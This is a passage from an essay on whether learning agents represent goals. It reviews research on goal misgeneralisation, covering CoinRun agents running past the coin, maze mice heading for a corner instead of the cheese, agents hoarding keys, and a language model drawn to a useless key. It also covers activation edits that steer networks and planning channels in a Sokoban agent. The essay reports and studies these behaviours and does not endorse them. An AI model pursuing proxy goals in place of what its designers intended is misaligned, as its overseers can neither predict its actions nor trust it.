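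The entry for the cheese is a better candidate for a goal representation than the 4.5 was. It concerns a particular situation, and moving the 10 to another row would send the mouse to that row's situation instead, by whatever route its other table allowed. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that agents that search forward through a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Still, the entry could just describe a fact, *eating this brings 10*. The rule of choosing the most rewarding sequence makes the cheese a goal, much as the charger robot's goal depended on both a detector and a rule.

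A third kind of agent receives its goal as an input. Suppose engineers show a mouse a picture of either cheese or water, and reward it for reaching whatever the picture shows. They can change the goal while the hall, the door and the mouse's information about them stay the same. The state that the picture produces in the mouse has the function of selecting an outcome, and it can do this through different movements, so there is a strong case that it has directive content. A picture of something new could get its content from the way earlier pictures corresponded to what the mouse had to reach. But the engineers would have to check that the mouse uses the picture. If every level with the cheese picture also had a red door, the mouse might have learned to use only the door's colour.

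A goal can also affect how an agent represents other things. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review an experiment in which monkeys looked at moving coloured dots and judged either their colour or their direction of movement. Activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on the task, even though the dots were the same. In another study, people in a scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Their brain activity reflected both which object it was and how useful it was for the current purpose.

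Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, build on this idea with a theory in which the description of possible situations depends on the goal. Standard reinforcement learning starts with the description and then assigns rewards to the situations. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route there as the same, but someone who also wants coffee has to separate the routes that pass the café from those that don't. Formally, a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, and distributions that are equally good for the goal form a single *telic state*. The theory also allows for goals that a reward signal may be unable to express, and Amir and colleagues cite recent theoretical work suggesting that such goals exist.

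If they are right, we can't always work out what an agent's detectors represent before asking what its goals are, because the goals helped determine which differences it detects. Their proposal is mainly a framework, supported by a review of other people's findings. But it fits a well-known case in which an agent appears to have learned nothing about the object its designers wanted it to pursue.

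### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended.

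In an experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with randomly placed coins. A program that just cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50% of them, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether it was pursuing the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The actor learns from these estimates. Across 950 images, the critic assigned much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and the highest when the character was touching the end wall. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases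 where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

There are at least three candidates for the agent's goal. The designers rewarded reaching the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor moved right. The three coincided throughout training, so the record of rewards fits them all. The researchers could distinguish the three only after training, by building levels in which they differed.

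The agent could instead be said to have had the coin as its goal and a false belief about where coins are. This has some appeal on Millikan's approach, because running right was rewarded only when there was a coin at the end. But an agent whose goal was the coin would presumably react to one in front of it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. They trained two supervisors to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. The supervisor that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The supervisor that received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% of the time without one. This second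 supervisor seemed to rely on ledges, where coins often were.

This evidence is indirect, since the second supervisor may have left a faint trace of the coin unused because ledges worked well enough. But if the trace is absent, the agent has no vehicle that could carry the content *coin*. On an account like Neander's, a state can represent only what earlier states of its type responded to, so none of the agent's states could then represent the coin.

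### Does the training history decide?

Changing the history does change the goal. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues found far less goal misgeneralisation. The pressure behind this was surprisingly weak. If an agent that ignored coins got 59% of the randomly placed ones anyway, it would lose on average only

0.02 × 0.41 × 10 = 0.08

points per level, out of a possible 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication by another group, it was enough to vary the coin's position within the last fifth of each level. The agent then went for coins anywhere.

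But an agent can keep the wrong goal even when pursuing it sometimes failed in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, going to the corner no longer always worked, yet the mouse kept relying on position until the region was quite large.

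In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Every line had been yellow in training, so the rewards did not favour colour over shape. The preference must have come from the way networks of this kind learn from images.

A third game had keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only chests earned a reward. After training on levels with twice as many chests as keys, the agent faced levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Q-learning illustrates how this can happen. An action that leads to a reward acquires a value of its own, and that value does not distinguish a means, such as collecting a key, from an end.

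The record of rewards therefore narrows down the possible goals but often leaves several. Copies of the network saved during training could show what training recruited, as with the Othello network's board pattern, but researchers would have to look inside the network to use them.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes divided, they could predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese or the corner in 82.4%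 of about 5,000 mazes. Always guessing the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids, or *channels*, each 16 squares by 16. In eleven of these channels, activity was high at the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues copied these channels' activity from one maze into the network while it was solving another. The substitution changed the most likely move at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse's movements mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry something else too.

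Mini and colleagues then raised one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in a single channel, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. But some places were hard to send it to, and moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing all eleven channels, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

The researchers describe the channels as representations of a goal, but the experiment also supports a weaker conclusion. The edit had roughly the effect that real cheese in that place would have had, so it may have made the network misrepresent where the cheese was without changing its goals. Similarly, someone who is told that the fridge is now in the garage will walk to the garage, but her desire for food hasn't changed. An edit to a goal would instead leave the represented position of the cheese unchanged and alter how the mouse responded to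 it, for instance by making the mouse keep away.

The network may not separate descriptive from directive content. If activity in these channels both registers cheese and draws the mouse towards it, the activity could have both kinds of content at once, like the hen's food call. A representation of the other goal, the corner, is harder to find. The corner never moves, so the network doesn't need a state that varies with the corner's position. A tendency to go up and right could be built into the network's connections instead.

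### Plans for pushing boxes

The clearest evidence for states about future actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets. The character can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves these puzzles even though its designers gave it no model of the game.

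The researchers trained simple probes on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the character would next step onto that square and the direction in which the character would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than similar ones given only the picture of the board. Their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets before the agent had moved. When the researchers made the agent wait for five turns, the predictions became more accurate, as if the agent were using the time to improve its plan.

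A reading like this might predict the character's route even if the activity being read did not influence it. To test whether it did, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activity so that it encoded *never* along the short route and movement onto the long one. The character took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

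These states are about pushes that haven't happened yet, and changing a state changes which push takes place. They therefore meet a requirement that the edited cheese channels may not. If one of these states doesn't match the future, the agent can make the future match it, as a shopper fills a basket to match a shopping list.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network makes its plans:

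1. Activity starts next to boxes and targets, in channels that each stand for a direction of movement.
2. The connections between channels extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They thereby encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game.
3. An obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path, removes its last steps and lets another route develop.
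4. When paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

When the 59 channels that hold the paths were prevented from carrying information from one turn to the next, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Some channels hold a box's later move through a square while another box still has to pass through it in a different direction. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a forty-by-forty board.

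A network can learn to plan without being trained on a model, so we can't tell from the name of the training method which of the earlier kinds of agent we have. The network's plan is also distinct from its goal. The network has channels that track the targets, and it builds paths backwards from the targets. But it apparently doesn't separately represent the goal that boxes should end up on targets. That goal is implicit in how the network uses those channels, and there is a clear case for attributing directive content only to the steps of the plan.

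### A language model on a grid

A language model can receive its goal in words. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on grids from 7×7 to 15×15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model could reason before each move. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

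A key in the grid did affect the model's behaviour. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt was competing with an association from training, since keys usually help in games. If so, we can't predict what the model will pursue from the instruction alone or the training history alone.

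They also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It nearly always marked the goal square as the goal but often marked its neighbours too, so the model's map seems to be blurred. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many failures came from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. Some of the agreement must be due to chance, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

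After the model had reasoned, probe accuracy fell from 75% to 60% for the map and rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the next move. Arghal and colleagues then replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the goal square was elsewhere. The moves didn't change when they did this in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had found the map. The moves changed only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The probe may therefore have read information that the model doesn't use in that form, and they leave the causal question open.

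Even a successful edit would have left open the question that arose for the mouse. A state that tracks the position of the goal square detects a square with a certain label, and the model would also need such a state to avoid that square. To find a state that represents the goal, researchers could keep the grid the same and change the instruction, say from reaching the goal square to reaching the key. A state would be a much better candidate for representing the goal if it changed with the instruction but not with the grid, and if it sent the model to the key when researchers copied it into another run.

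### Unity of purpose

One could also try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour rather than its internal states. Langosco and colleagues formalised this for a small grid by asking whether a path was more probable if it came from an agent heading for some square or from a device following a fixed rule. By this method, a system that went to its goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. One that had memorised a single route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, had a probability of only 0.0674. The method therefore distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from pursuing none. The researchers acknowledge that it soon becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to say in advance how likely each goal is.

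It is also hard to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour when the agent has a mistaken picture of its surroundings, like the language model with its blurred map. Nor can behaviour be used to distinguish Butlin's copycat from the original, because they make the same moves. Looking inside the agent avoids both problems, but *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) argues that this approach leaves out a requirement for some unity of purpose, which the behavioural approach includes automatically.

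Goals attributed on the basis of behaviour will fit together to some extent, because whoever attributes them has to find a pattern that makes sense as a whole. Nothing guarantees this if goals are real internal states, each with its own content. Shea therefore argues that an account of agency in terms of internal representations should also cover whether the system has ways of keeping its goals from undermining one another. In a summary from April 2026, Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends. If the balance between these goals keeps shifting, the person may undermine each in turn for the sake of the other and achieve neither.

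Shea treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the better its ways of achieving unity and of working out how to reach its goals. The need for unity also grows as a system becomes more sophisticated, because it has more ways to work against itself. This seems right about agency, but unity doesn't give any state its content. Even if a network playing Sokoban kept switching between plans, the steps of each plan would still be about pushing boxes.

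The requirement helps with the experiments. The CoinRun agent's critic assigned a high value to reaching the wall, but its actor went past it. This looks like a lack of unity, though it did no harm while the wall was solid. The maze network may or may not have unity. Going to the cheese when it is near and to the corner otherwise may be a stable way of balancing its two goals. But suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese whenever it is within five squares, and the only route to the cheese first leads away, to a distance of six. The mouse would set off for the cheese, turn back towards the corner when it was six squares from the cheese, and turn towards the cheese again once it was within five. Each of its states could represent a definite goal, but the mouse would keep turning back and reach neither the cheese nor the corner.
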